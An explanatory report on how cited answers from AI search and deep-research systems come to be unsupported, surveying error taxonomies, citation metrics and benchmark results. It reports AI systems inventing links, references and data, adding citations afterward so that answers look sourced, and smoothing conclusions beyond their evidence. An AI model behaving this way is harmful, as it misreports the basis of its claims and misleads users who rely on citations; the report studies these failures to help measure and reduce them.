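# Synthesis errors and retrieval errors in AI search answers: how cited answers come to be unsupported

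## What makes a cited answer unsupported?

An AI search system reads web pages, combines what it finds into a written answer, and attaches links to pages as evidence. These links, called citations, let a reader check the answer without repeating the search, but only if the cited pages contain the information in the answer. If they do not, the answer is unsupported, although it looks the same on the screen as a well-sourced one.

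Many of these systems now perform agentic search, in which an AI model decides what to look up, opens pages and repeats this process before it answers. A deep-research system is an agentic search system built to run for many steps and return a long report with citations. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for agentic search, includes a study in which people did 30 of its tasks by hand and visited an average of 110 web pages per task. Few users will read that many pages to check an answer, so their trust in it depends largely on its citations.

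### From question to cited answer

In an invented example, a user asks for the 2026 price of a bicycle. Two web pages are relevant, and both are accurate. Page A gives 2,490 euros for the 2026 model, and page B gives 2,290 euros for the 2025 model.

The model first decides whether to search. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for search in its Claude models, lists current prices among the requests that lead to a search and established facts among those that Claude answers directly. If the model searches, it writes a query, such as the bicycle's name with "2026 price". For a complicated question, it may write several sub-queries. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of the field, describes systems that run sub-queries in parallel, systems that run them in sequence because each depends on the last result, and systems that explore a branching tree of them.

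The search tool returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet, which is a short excerpt from the page. Snippets leave out information, so the one for page B might show the bicycle's name and "2,290 euros" but not the model year.

To see more, the model has to open the page. The research agent in *OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has three tools: "search" returns the result list, "open" fetches the full page, and "find" locates an exact string of text within it. OpenAI's developer documentation lists the same three actions for its own web search. Opening a page is optional, however, and *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that rely on snippets and never inspect the pages behind them.

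The process then repeats. Li and colleagues write each round as a triplet (*r*, *a*, *o*), where *r* is the model's reasoning, *a* is the action it takes and *o* is the resulting observation, such as a result list or the text of a page. The model chooses its next *r* and *a* based on the question and all earlier triplets, until it stops calling tools and writes its answer. A simple factual question typically takes one to three searches, according to Anthropic, and a comparison of several items can take ten or more. Some runs that Li and colleagues generated contain over 100 tool calls. The trace is the record of a run, including its searches, opened pages and intermediate notes.

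A model can hold only so much text at once, so longer runs need notes, and deep-research systems often split the work among several components. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, found the same roles in several open-source systems. A searcher condenses the retrieved pages into summaries and snippets, a researcher turns these into notes with citations, and an orchestrator, which directs the others, assembles the final report. The orchestrator may therefore be working from notes on summaries of pages. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, in which both the content and the citations can change along the way. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds that deep-research agents, despite differences in layout, increasingly converge on the sequence "plan, retrieve, read, update, and synthesize".

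The citations come last. In OpenAI's format, a citation records a page's address and title, and the start and end positions of the passage it accompanies in the answer. Anthropic's format also includes up to 150 characters of the cited text. Some systems use a separate component to add citations. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* shows a lead agent, several search subagents that work in parallel, and a citation subagent. In every case, the citation points to a page, but its format doesn't guarantee that the page supports the passage. The citations also don't show everything the system read. OpenAI offers developers a full list of the pages consulted, which is often longer than the list of pages cited.

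Model memory, meaning what a model learned in training rather than what it has just retrieved, can enter at more than one of these points. The model may skip the search, and *Mind2Web 2* reports that models sometimes did so even on tasks that required current information from the web. It may also search, find only part of what it needs and fill the gap from memory while writing. Yu and colleagues observed this in long reports whose required structure called for more than the evidence provided. A model trained on text that included last year's bicycle price could write "2,290 euros" without opening any page. If that sentence is then given a citation, the reader cannot see that the figure did not come from the cited page.

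### Claims and support

The unit of checking is the claim, a single checkable statement in an answer. A sentence often contains just one claim, but "the 2026 model costs 2,490 euros and weighs 11 kilograms" contains two, and a cited page might support only the first. Many evaluations still count whole sentences because they are easier to separate, so a sentence fails if any of its claims is unsupported.

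A page supports a claim if someone who read only that page could conclude that the claim holds. This definition goes back to Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021). *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* proposes testing whether an ordinary reader would agree that "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the source passage and *s* is the claim. The wording need not match. In one of the paper's examples, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album. It supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, although the reader has to work out his age from the two dates.

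The test becomes harder to apply when the inference needs outside knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues describe a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but a reader must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical versions. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a source supports a claim that requires this much from the reader.

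*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checks separately whether a link opens and whether the page deals with the topic of the claim. These conditions are easy to mistake for support, but a page can meet both without containing the fact. Page B would pass both checks for a claim about the 2026 price. It is a near-miss page, one that is on the right topic but lacks the needed fact or gives it for another item, date or place.

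Researchers also disagree about partial support. *ResearcherBench* (2025) counts a claim as supported if its facts appear "entirely or partially" in the source, while *CompareDR* (2026) counts a claim as only partially supported if the source supports just one component of it. The stricter reading fits the purpose of a citation better, because a reader who relies on a claim relies on all of it. A claim is therefore unsupported if its cited pages, taken together, do not support all of it.

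### Citation recall and citation precision

Two measures summarize how well the citations in an answer do their job. Both come, in the form used here, from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. The first is citation recall:

citation recall = (claims needing a citation that their cited pages support) ÷ (all claims needing a citation)

Liu and colleagues held that every statement about the outside world, even an obvious one, needs a citation, because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. A claim without any citation therefore counts as a failure. The rare exceptions include questions to the user and the system's remarks about itself.

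In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) turn the same idea into a test that a computer can apply. A claim scores 1 if it cites at least one passage and the cited passages, joined into one text, entail it. Otherwise it scores 0. The answer's recall is the average of its claims' scores.

Recall alone would reward a system for citing everything in sight. As Liu and colleagues point out, an answer that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall and be useless to check. The second measure, citation precision, therefore looks at the citations one by one:

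citation precision = (citations that help to support the claim they are attached to) ÷ (all citations)

The phrase "help to support" matters when no single page is enough. Liu and colleagues use the sentence "Health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol levels", with one page cited for cardiovascular health and another for cholesterol. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so recall is 1 out of 1. Precision is 2 out of 2, because Liu and colleagues count a partly supporting page as a success if the cited pages jointly support the claim and none of them does so alone. Without this rule, precision would be 0 out of 2, and a system would lose points for combining sources properly.

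Gao and colleagues reach the same verdict with a different test. They call a citation irrelevant if it does not support the claim by itself and the other citations support the claim without it. The page on cholesterol does not support the sentence without the page on the heart, so the page on the heart is not irrelevant.

Citation F1 is the harmonic mean of citation precision and citation recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

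### Support is not truth

Neither measure records whether a claim is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoided judging factuality and left the trustworthiness of the source to other methods. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, likewise treats source quality and the fidelity of claims to their sources as separate research questions.

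A claim can be supported but false because the cited page is wrong. If an answer copied a misprint from page A, it would still be supported. Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, describes a more troubling case, in which a reporter at the American newsroom ProPublica encountered a feedback loop between Google's AI answers and a fictional website for a real company. The phone numbers listed online for this supposed multinational oil storage firm matched those of a Houston baklava caterer, a Dallas-area taxi service and an OB-GYN office. An AI answer that accurately repeats and links to such a website is fully supported in the sense defined above.

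Sources can also contradict each other. *Mind2Web 2* examined one answer that cited two pages to support a year, one showing 2016 and the other 2017. The automated judge accepted the answer because the benchmark requires only one valid supporting source, but a human evaluator relied on the conflicting page and marked the answer wrong.

The reverse case, a claim that is true but unsupported, arises easily when a model answers from memory. Gao and colleagues had a 2023 version of ChatGPT answer ambiguous factual questions, either by citing five retrieved passages as it wrote or by answering from memory, after which a separate program attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers were almost equally correct, containing 40.4% of the expected short answers with retrieval and 38.3% from memory, but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%. The citations added afterward made the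 answers look sourced, but even when an answer was right, a reader often could not confirm it from the cited text.

### Four answers to one question

The bicycle example can now show how support fails. The table gives four possible answers to the question about the 2026 price.

| Answer | Page cited | What the search retrieved | True? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,490 euros | A | Page A | Yes | Supported |
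| 2,390 euros | A | Page A | No | Synthesis error |
| 2,290 euros | B | Page B, but not page A | No | Retrieval error |
| 2,490 euros | B | Pages A and B | Yes | Misattribution |

The terms "synthesis error" and "retrieval error" come from *Mind2Web 2*. A synthesis error is an unsupported claim made from pages that did contain the right information. The system that answered 2,390 euros had retrieved the correct price but misstated it in the answer, so it did not need to search further.

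A retrieval error is an unsupported claim made because the search returned no page with the needed information. The system that answered 2,290 euros copied the figure correctly from page B, but that is the price of the 2025 model, and page B does not support any claim about 2026. The system could have written that it had found only last year's price, but it presented that price as the answer.

Misattribution is citing the wrong page for a claim that another retrieved page supports. A user who reads "2,490 euros" and follows the link to page B finds a lower price for an older model, and may well conclude that the answer is wrong when it is right. It makes sense to separate misattribution from synthesis error, because the price is correct and only the citation is wrong. The answers of 2,390 and 2,290 euros are fabrications, whatever the cause, because no retrieved page supports either as the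 2026 price.

Citation recall and precision do not distinguish among these three failures. Each scores 0 on both measures, while the correct answer with the correct link scores 1 on both. Different errors can also produce the same answer. If the system had retrieved page A as well and still answered 2,290 euros with a link to page B, the user would see the same sentence and citation, but the cause would now be a synthesis error, because the right price was among the retrieved pages. A reader who opens page B can see that the claim is unsupported, but someone has to look at the trace to learn why.

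## What kinds of error have researchers distinguished?

Researchers classify the errors of agentic search systems in several ways, depending on what each group could see. Commercial products often show little more than the answer and its links, whereas an open-source system can save a complete trace. As a result, "retrieval" and "synthesis" can mean different things in different papers.

### Errors in the answer

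Synthesis errors and retrieval errors are two of the seven categories of error in *Mind2Web 2*, a benchmark that appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It has 130 tasks in 24 subject areas. A typical task asks for facts that are easy to look up but tedious to collect, such as the Nobel Prize winners of two decades or a set of furniture that fits a budget. Every fact in the answer needs a link.

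Human annotators labeled errors in answers to 30 of these tasks, chosen at random. For each task, they labeled one answer from each of five systems: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity Pro Search, OpenAI Deep Research, OpenAI Operator (an agent that works in a web browser much as a person does) and Hugging Face Open Deep Research, an open-source system that ran on OpenAI's o3 model. They also labeled answers by human participants. All the answers date from April to June 2025.

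The annotators first compared each answer's text with the task, then followed the links for each key piece of information. An answer could receive several labels.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information not found | The system states that it could not find the information | Perplexity Pro Search found no chain of connections between the actor Chris Evans and a US president born before 1920, although one exists |
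| Partial missing | The answer has fewer items or steps than the task requires | ChatGPT Search listed Nobel Prize winners for 2004–2014 instead of 2004–2024 |
| Criteria violation | The answer breaks a condition of the task or contains an error visible in its text | Operator proposed a $1,277.97 shopping list for a budget of $200 to $600 |
| Invalid attribution | The link is expired, malformed or invented | Operator invented three links in the style of Federal Reserve and Reuters addresses |
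| Missing attribution | The claim has no link | Operator gave the birthplaces of Nobel Prize winners without sources |
| Synthesis error | The linked page has the needed information, but the answer misstates it | The page shows a price of $220, and the answer gives $230 |
| Retrieval error | The linked page is irrelevant and does not support the claim | The answer lists every character's abilities in the game *Marvel Rivals*, but the page covers only team-up abilities |

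Synthesis errors and retrieval errors are the two kinds of "unsupported answer". An annotator considers this category only if there is a link and it opens. The annotator then chooses between the two errors by checking whether the linked page contains the information the task needs.

This procedure reveals little about why an answer went wrong. One human participant found the official page for the Pritzker Prize-winning architect Liu Jiakun but wrote his name as "Lia". This also counts as a synthesis error, although the cause was carelessness. Similarly, an answer can be classed as invalid attribution even when the search succeeded. In a task about fellowships, Operator opened the correct page but reported a web address that differed from the real one by a few words.

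The definition of a retrieval error is also stricter than its use. *Mind2Web 2* describes the source in such a case as "totally irrelevant", but attributes the error to pages that are "similar but not precisely aligned with the task requirements", which lead the agent to invent plausible details. The instructions to annotators are inconsistent in the same way. In one of their examples, a task about the K-pop songs in the game *Just Dance*, the cited source is a discussion page without a track list. Both this page and the one on *Marvel Rivals* are related to the task but don't match it exactly. The broader reading, which includes such pages, makes more sense because a working link to one would otherwise fit none of the seven categories.

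The annotators judged the page the answer cited, which is not always the best page the system retrieved. Under their rules, the misattributed answer in the bicycle example would look like a retrieval error, even though the search had found the right page. The label reliably describes the citation, but it is weaker evidence about the search.

The benchmark also excludes claims that can only be checked against two pages together, because its tasks let an evaluator check each fact on a single page. Errors in joining facts from different sources may therefore be more common in open-ended research than in these tasks.

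*Mind2Web 2* plots the frequency of each category in a bar chart without printed values. It reports that synthesis errors were pronounced in ChatGPT Search and Perplexity Pro Search, which had to combine many sources without tools such as a code interpreter. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of tasks whose answer had an invalid attribution or was unsupported. With 30 answers per system, the rate was 23% (seven answers) for OpenAI Deep Research and at least 50% for each of the other four systems. Because the rate combines invented links with both kinds of unsupported answer, it cannot show whether searching or writing caused more of the errors.

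### Failures in long reports

A research report can fail in more ways than a list of Nobel Prize winners. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), Zhang, Zhu, Ren and colleagues of the OPPO AI Agent Team introduced a benchmark called FINDER and a classification of failures called DEFT. FINDER has 100 research tasks with 419 checklist items. Seven experts created the tasks by expanding short questions from an older benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, into detailed assignments. One question, on how the psychological need for closure affects people's acceptance of misinformation, became a request for a paper of at least 6,000 words with at least 30 references from peer-reviewed journals. A system that finds only a dozen suitable articles must either give too few references or fill the gap some other way.

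DEFT draws on about 1,000 reports by a range of systems. Zhang and colleagues built it with grounded theory, a method from the social sciences in which researchers derive categories from their material instead of fixing them in advance. The work had three stages:

1. Five language models from different companies wrote an analysis of each failed run and named the problems they found, starting from a few seed concepts in earlier research. The team merged similar concepts and dropped rare ones, which left 51.
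2. Three human experts independently labeled samples of 24 or 54 runs, discussed their disagreements for about five hours after each round and revised the categories. After three rounds, 14 failure modes remained.
3. The team grouped the 14 modes under reasoning, retrieval and generation. It then examined 36 runs by two agents that had played no part in building the scheme, and found no new modes.

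Reasoning accounted for 28.14% of all failures, retrieval for 33.10% and generation for 38.76%. Given how the five retrieval modes are defined, these figures don't show whether finding information or writing the answer is the weaker skill.

| Mode under "retrieval" | Share of all failures | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient external information acquisition | 16.30% | The system gathers too little outside information and relies on model memory |
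| Information handling deficiency | 2.26% | It fails to extract or use important information from the sources it has |
| Information integration failure | 2.91% | It combines sources inconsistently, which leads to contradictions or unsubstantiated claims |
| Information representation misalignment | 2.91% | It presents information without regard to the user's needs or the reliability of the evidence |
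| Verification mechanism failure | 8.72% | It does not verify sources or cross-check data before writing |

Of the five failure modes grouped under "retrieval", only insufficient acquisition concerns finding evidence. Zhang and colleagues place handling, integration and representation after a successful initial search, and verification at the end of the process. These four modes make up 16.80% of all failures, slightly more than half of the 33.10% classed as "retrieval". Insufficient acquisition makes up the other 16.30%, which is the better starting point for estimating how often systems failed to find what they needed.

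Even the smaller figure does not measure the rate of retrieval errors as *Mind2Web 2* uses the term. The example of insufficient acquisition is a review of how genes move between species, written by the open-source agent OpenManus. The task called for research from 2016 to 2025, but most of the cited sources dated from 2015 or earlier. Relying on older sources made the review poor, but an old article can still fully support the claim that cites it.

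The most common single failure mode in DEFT, at 18.95%, is a generation error called strategic content fabrication, in which the system produces plausible but unfounded methods, data or references that imitate scholarly work. The word "strategic" suggests a purpose, but an invented reference alone does not prove one. The definition also does not specify whether good evidence was available. A system might invent a statistic because its search found none, or despite having the right one in its notes.

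Zhang and colleagues found that insufficient acquisition and fabrication tend to occur together, and they interpret this as poor retrieval leading the system to confidently invent claims. The correlation fits that explanation but does not prove it, because a difficult task could cause both. If the explanation is right, the same chain of events produces a retrieval error, the missing evidence, and a generation error, the invented claim.

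DEFT classifies one case of invented content as a reasoning failure. Perplexity Deep Research was given a task on two decades of research into corrosion inhibitors for carbon steel, which required statistics from bibliographic databases. The system could not access the databases, but it kept to its original outline of 11 chapters and filled the sections with internally generated content. DEFT categorizes this as "rigid planning strategy" because the system did not revise its plan. A reader of the report would still find claims without evidence, as with fabrication.

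The overall shares also hide large differences between systems. FINDER converts the number of errors in a category into a score:

*S* = |*D*| × cos((*E* ÷ |*D*|) × π/2)

Here |*D*| is the number of tasks and *E* is the number of errors. With 100 tasks, a system with no errors scores 100, and one with 100 errors scores 0. The first few errors have little effect, and 15 errors lower the score by less than three points. The error counts can be calculated from the published scores by solving for *E*. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had 15 retrieval errors and 29 generation errors, and o3 Deep Research had 74 and 71. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 38 retrieval errors and more than twice as many generation errors, at 87.

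Zhang and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely the labels of human experts and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed on the three broad groups. This measure equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average was 0.82 for reports by OpenManus and 0.85 for those by WebThinker, another open-source system. These values indicate good agreement, but they do not show whether a person and a model would agree on narrower categories, such as whether a report suffers from poor handling or poor integration of information.

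### Errors in the trace

Yu and colleagues worked from complete traces and separated system-level errors, in which a tool call or page request fails, from task-level errors, in which the tools work but the agent searches badly or misuses what it finds. This distinction keeps evaluators from attributing a failure to the model's reasoning when a website blocked its request.

There are ten types of system-level error. For example, an agent may write a command that the software cannot parse, paste a web address into a search engine instead of opening the page, or request a page that no longer exists. In 100 tasks from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, the model MiroThinker-30B took 4,666 steps and ran into anti-scraping barriers in 392 of them. Agents often recover from such errors by trying another route. On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, the same model made system-level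 errors in 72% of its steps and still answered 63% of the questions correctly.

Task-level errors depend on the kind of task. For agents that look for a specific fact, Yu and colleagues distinguish five:

- observation neglect, in which the agent retrieves the relevant information but does not use it
- surface-level skimming, in which it relies on snippets without opening the pages
- premature stopping
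- the "rabbit hole trap", in which it keeps following irrelevant paths
- ineffective queries

Observation neglect is the only one of these errors that requires a successful search. On the BrowseComp tasks, failure to find the evidence was much more common than failure to use it. Ineffective queries affected 47 runs by MiroThinker-30B and 41 by GPT-5-mini, while observation neglect affected 12 and 2. But BrowseComp selects for facts that are hard to find, so the balance could differ on other tasks.

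This scheme includes three task-level errors for deep-research systems. In contradiction neglect, the agent fails to reconcile conflicting evidence or relies too heavily on one source. In synthesis hallucination, it fills gaps in the evidence with content that the retrieved sources do not support. In goal drifting, it strays from the original request.

Despite their similar names, "synthesis hallucination" and "synthesis error" are nearly opposites. A synthesis error in *Mind2Web 2* requires a page with the right information, while synthesis hallucination typically arises when the evidence is incomplete. For example, an agent writing a report on the economic effects of small airports could not open many of the sources it cited, including a study of Dane County's airport, yet it gave precise figures for that airport: 5,512 direct jobs and $425.3 million in wages. Yu and colleagues call this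 synthesis hallucination, but it is closer to a retrieval error because no page the agent opened contained the figures.

The same report has another problem, closer to a synthesis error. For Rapid City Regional Airport, a search snippet gave direct spending of $295 million in 2023, but the report used $153 million and did not explain the discrepancy. This falls under contradiction neglect because the agent had retrieved conflicting information and did not resolve it.

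In a study published in 2026, Yu and colleagues tested two deep-research frameworks, open-deep-research with GPT-5 and step-deep-research with Step-3.5-Flash, on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench. Synthesis hallucination occurred in 25 reports by open-deep-research and 80 by step-deep-research. Goal drifting was more common in open-deep-research, with 51 reports against 7. Contradiction neglect occurred in 10 reports by open-deep-research and 23 by step-deep-research. Open-deep-research produced 44 reports with no task-level error, and step-deep-research produced 13.

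These categories overlap. Of the 25 open-deep-research reports with synthesis hallucination, 20 also drifted from the goal, and only 5 had no other error. For step-deep-research, 60 of the 80 reports with synthesis hallucination had no other error, so unsupported content was that framework's main weakness. Yu and colleagues changed both the framework and the model, so their experiment can't show which caused the difference.

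There are reasons to be cautious about these counts. GPT-5 judged every report, including those it had written through open-deep-research. People read a sample of traces to develop the categories, but Yu and colleagues don't report how well the judge's labels agreed with human labels. They also don't publish the judge's instructions for deep-research reports. The published instructions for the fact-finding tasks omit observation neglect and surface-level skimming, although the results include counts for both.

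The gap between the frameworks may be smaller than the figures of 25 and 80 suggest. Their scores were closer on FACT, DeepResearch Bench's measure of citation quality, where open-deep-research scored 0.468 and step-deep-research 0.414. The two measures probably differ because a report is labelled a "synthesis hallucination" whether it contains one unsupported passage or fifty.

### How the schemes correspond

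Other researchers classify errors differently. Hirsch and colleagues, who compared deep-research systems to a game of telephone, use four error types to track claims from one component to the next. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), based on experts' assessments of answers about their own papers, separates misattributed or fabricated citations from failures to combine several papers. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) proposes the PING taxonomy, named after propagation, intent, noise-induced and grounding hallucinations.

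The table below matches the categories by their definitions. The matches are approximate, and PING's propagation category, which covers errors carried over from earlier steps, has no close counterpart in the other schemes.

| What happened | *Mind2Web 2* | DEFT | Yu and colleagues | PING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search found no page with the fact, and the system wrote a claim anyway | Retrieval error | Insufficient acquisition for the cause, fabrication for the result | Synthesis hallucination | Grounding |
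| A retrieved page had the fact, but the answer misstated it | Synthesis error | Information handling deficiency or integration failure | Contradiction neglect if sources conflicted, otherwise synthesis hallucination | Grounding |
| A retrieved page had the fact, but the system overlooked it | No separate category | Information handling deficiency | Observation neglect | Noise-induced |
| The claim was right, but its link was wrong | Invalid attribution if the link was dead, retrieval error if it led to an irrelevant page | No separate category | No separate category | No separate category |
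| The claim had no link | Missing attribution | Verification mechanism failure | No separate category | No separate category |
| The answer did not meet the request | Information not found, partial missing or criteria violation | Failure to understand requirements or content specification deviation | Goal drifting | Intent |

Even if the studies used the same names for errors, their percentages would not be comparable, because they are shares of different things. *Mind2Web 2* gives the share of tasks whose answers contain each error. DEFT gives the share of all failures that belong to each mode, so its figures add up to 100%. Yu and colleagues count the reports in which each error occurs at least once, so one report can count toward several errors.

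A large share of errors in DEFT can mean that a failure is common or that other failures are rare. For example, open-deep-research's 100 reports received 86 error labels, 25 of them for synthesis hallucination. Synthesis hallucination therefore affected 25% of reports but made up 29% of errors. If a new version fixed goal drifting and changed nothing else, the 51 labels for drifting would disappear and synthesis hallucination would rise to 71% of errors, though it would still affect the same 25 reports.

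The tasks and the evidence also differ. An answer of a few hundred words about prices and prizewinners has far fewer places for an unsupported claim than a 6,000-word paper with 30 references. The annotators of *Mind2Web 2* worked from answers and cited pages, while GPT-5 had the traces of the deep-research runs.

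## How is correct source material distorted when it is combined?

In a synthesis error, the source page has the right information, but the answer distorts it. The table lists seven ways this happens, along with the kind of evidence for each and invented examples about bicycles.

| Mechanism | What the pages contain | What the answer states | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed detail | The bicycle costs 2,490 euros | It costs 2,940 euros | Experiments on editing and summarizing |
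| Merged items | The touring model weighs 14 kg and the racing model 8 kg | The touring model weighs 8 kg | Experiments on related tasks, and examples |
| Lost qualification | In a trial with 12 riders, a new saddle reduced back pain | The saddle reduces back pain | Large experiments on summaries and research reports |
| Smoothed conflict | One page gives a battery range of 80 km, another 110 km | The range is 110 km | Experiments with conflicting documents |
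| Gap filled from memory | The cited page does not mention a warranty | The warranty lasts five years | Experiments with mixed results |
| Citation added afterward | A page mentions the bicycle but not its price | A price from model memory, with a link to that page | One experiment on one model |
| Unsupported conclusion | One page reports a lighter frame, another reports higher sales | The lighter frame raised sales | Examples only |

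Most of the experiments gave models the documents directly instead of letting them search. This rules out a failed search as the cause of an error, but the error rates may differ in live search.

### Changed details

The simplest distortion is a wrong number, unit or date, such as the price of $230 in *Mind2Web 2* where the page gave $220. The largest experiment on whether models preserve such details is about editing. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers and recipes. They paired each instruction with its reverse. For example, a model had to split a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then, in a new session, merge the files back into one. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference in content is damage. The scoring depends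 on meaning, so changing 200 grams of butter to 800 would lower a recipe's score by many points, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms would not lower it at all.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the documents scored 96.8 out of 100 after two edits and 80.9 after 20. Over the same edits, the scores fell from 94.3 to 71.5 with GPT-5.4 and from 94.2 to 73.1 with Claude Opus 4.6. Laban and colleagues found that the models made a few severe errors rather than many small ones. The scores also count deleted content, so they don't show how often a number changed. The scores after two edits are the closer comparison for a short search answer, which involves far fewer than 20 rewrites.

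Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, tested a task closer to what a search system does. They gave five models sets of 2 to 10 news articles or conversations and asked for bullet points on one subtopic. Up to 75% of the content was "hallucinated", but this figure counts every point that did not match a reference list for the subtopic, including true statements that were off topic or too general.

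The researchers then checked by hand more than 700 points from summaries of only two documents. In the news summaries, 9–37% of errors, depending on the model, misrepresented a detail, for example by turning one person's opinion into a general claim. Another 0–9% were fabrications. Most of the rest were uninformative, redundant or off-topic points. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, are now old, and each percentage is based on only 25 to 60 errors. The study still shows that a summary can have a high "hallucination rate" but few invented facts.

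### Similar items merged

A model can also state a correct fact about the wrong thing. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, describe a case in which ChemCrow, an AI agent for chemistry, planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used other catalysts or starting materials. They attribute this to how search systems measure similarity. Such systems rate two papers about the same treatment and symptom as similar, even if one found that the treatment works and the other found that it doesn't. This explanation is plausible, but the paper supports it only with examples and does not test it.

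Models rarely mix facts up when the input is short and clearly structured. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models turn lists of one to nine facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. An LLM judge, Kimi K3, checked the outputs for errors. The two largest models, Qwen3.5 122B and gpt-oss-120b, linked the right entities in the wrong way in about 1% of outputs and added or substituted a wrong entity in fewer than 1%. The three smallest models made the first kind of error in 4–6% of outputs and the second in 2–5%.

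Whole studies are easier to confuse with one another. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) examined how models answer a researcher who asks whether anyone has already studied a question. One question was whether a model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict which personal information they will share in a conversation. GPT-6 Sol replied that this had "substantially" been studied, but the paper it cited had tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history.

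Zyskind tested this systematically by changing core parts, such as the method or the outcome, of questions that published papers had answered. The tested models were OpenAI's Astra and Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet. When the original paper differed from the new question in several core parts, the models still classified it as answering the question or differing in only one part 48% of the time. For other related papers with several differences, the rate was 6%.

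A second test used 40 questions from papers newly accepted at a 2026 conference. Of 43 claims that a cited paper was a near match, 34 were wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims. The models could usually recognize the differences that their ordinary answers obscured. Some of the improvement may have come from reading more, because the separate checks included a paper's full text when available.

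### Lost qualifications

Scientific findings usually come with limits, such as a dose, a period or a group of patients. One clinical trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B summarized this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary omits the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo.

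This example comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original abstracts and articles. Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether each summary turned a statement about a specific group into one about a whole category, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. The table shows how often recent models introduced at least one of these changes when they summarized 100 medical abstracts in March 2025. One prompt asked only for a summary, and the other also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

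| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with experts' summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the articles.

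These figures measure broader wording, which is not always false. For example, the study counts a change from "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats to "does not significantly increase" them, which many readers would accept. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified each generalization. They argue that when a user asks only for a summary, it should keep the original scope even if the evidence supports a broader claim.

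The cause is uncertain. One possibility is that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident ones. Another is that models write more generics, which are unqualified statements about whole categories, because they rate them as more credible than people do. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated scientific conclusions, including generics, higher than laypeople and experts did.

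Research reports have the same problem on a larger scale, because their conclusions often rest on many sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses the term "smoothing" for conclusions that have some support but are stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. For each main conclusion in a report, one agent searches all the documents the report cites for supporting evidence, and another searches them for evidence that limits or contradicts the conclusion. An LLM judge then compares the conclusion with all this evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The paper treats scores of 3 or more as materially misleading.

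On ResearcherBench questions, 93% of Gemini Deep Research's conclusions scored at least 3. The share was about 60% for Claude Sonnet 5, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For two open research agents, DR Tulu and QUEST, it was 61% and 55%. The exact shares depend heavily on the judge. In a sample of 73 conclusions, one human annotator confirmed only 62% of those the judge had scored at least 3.

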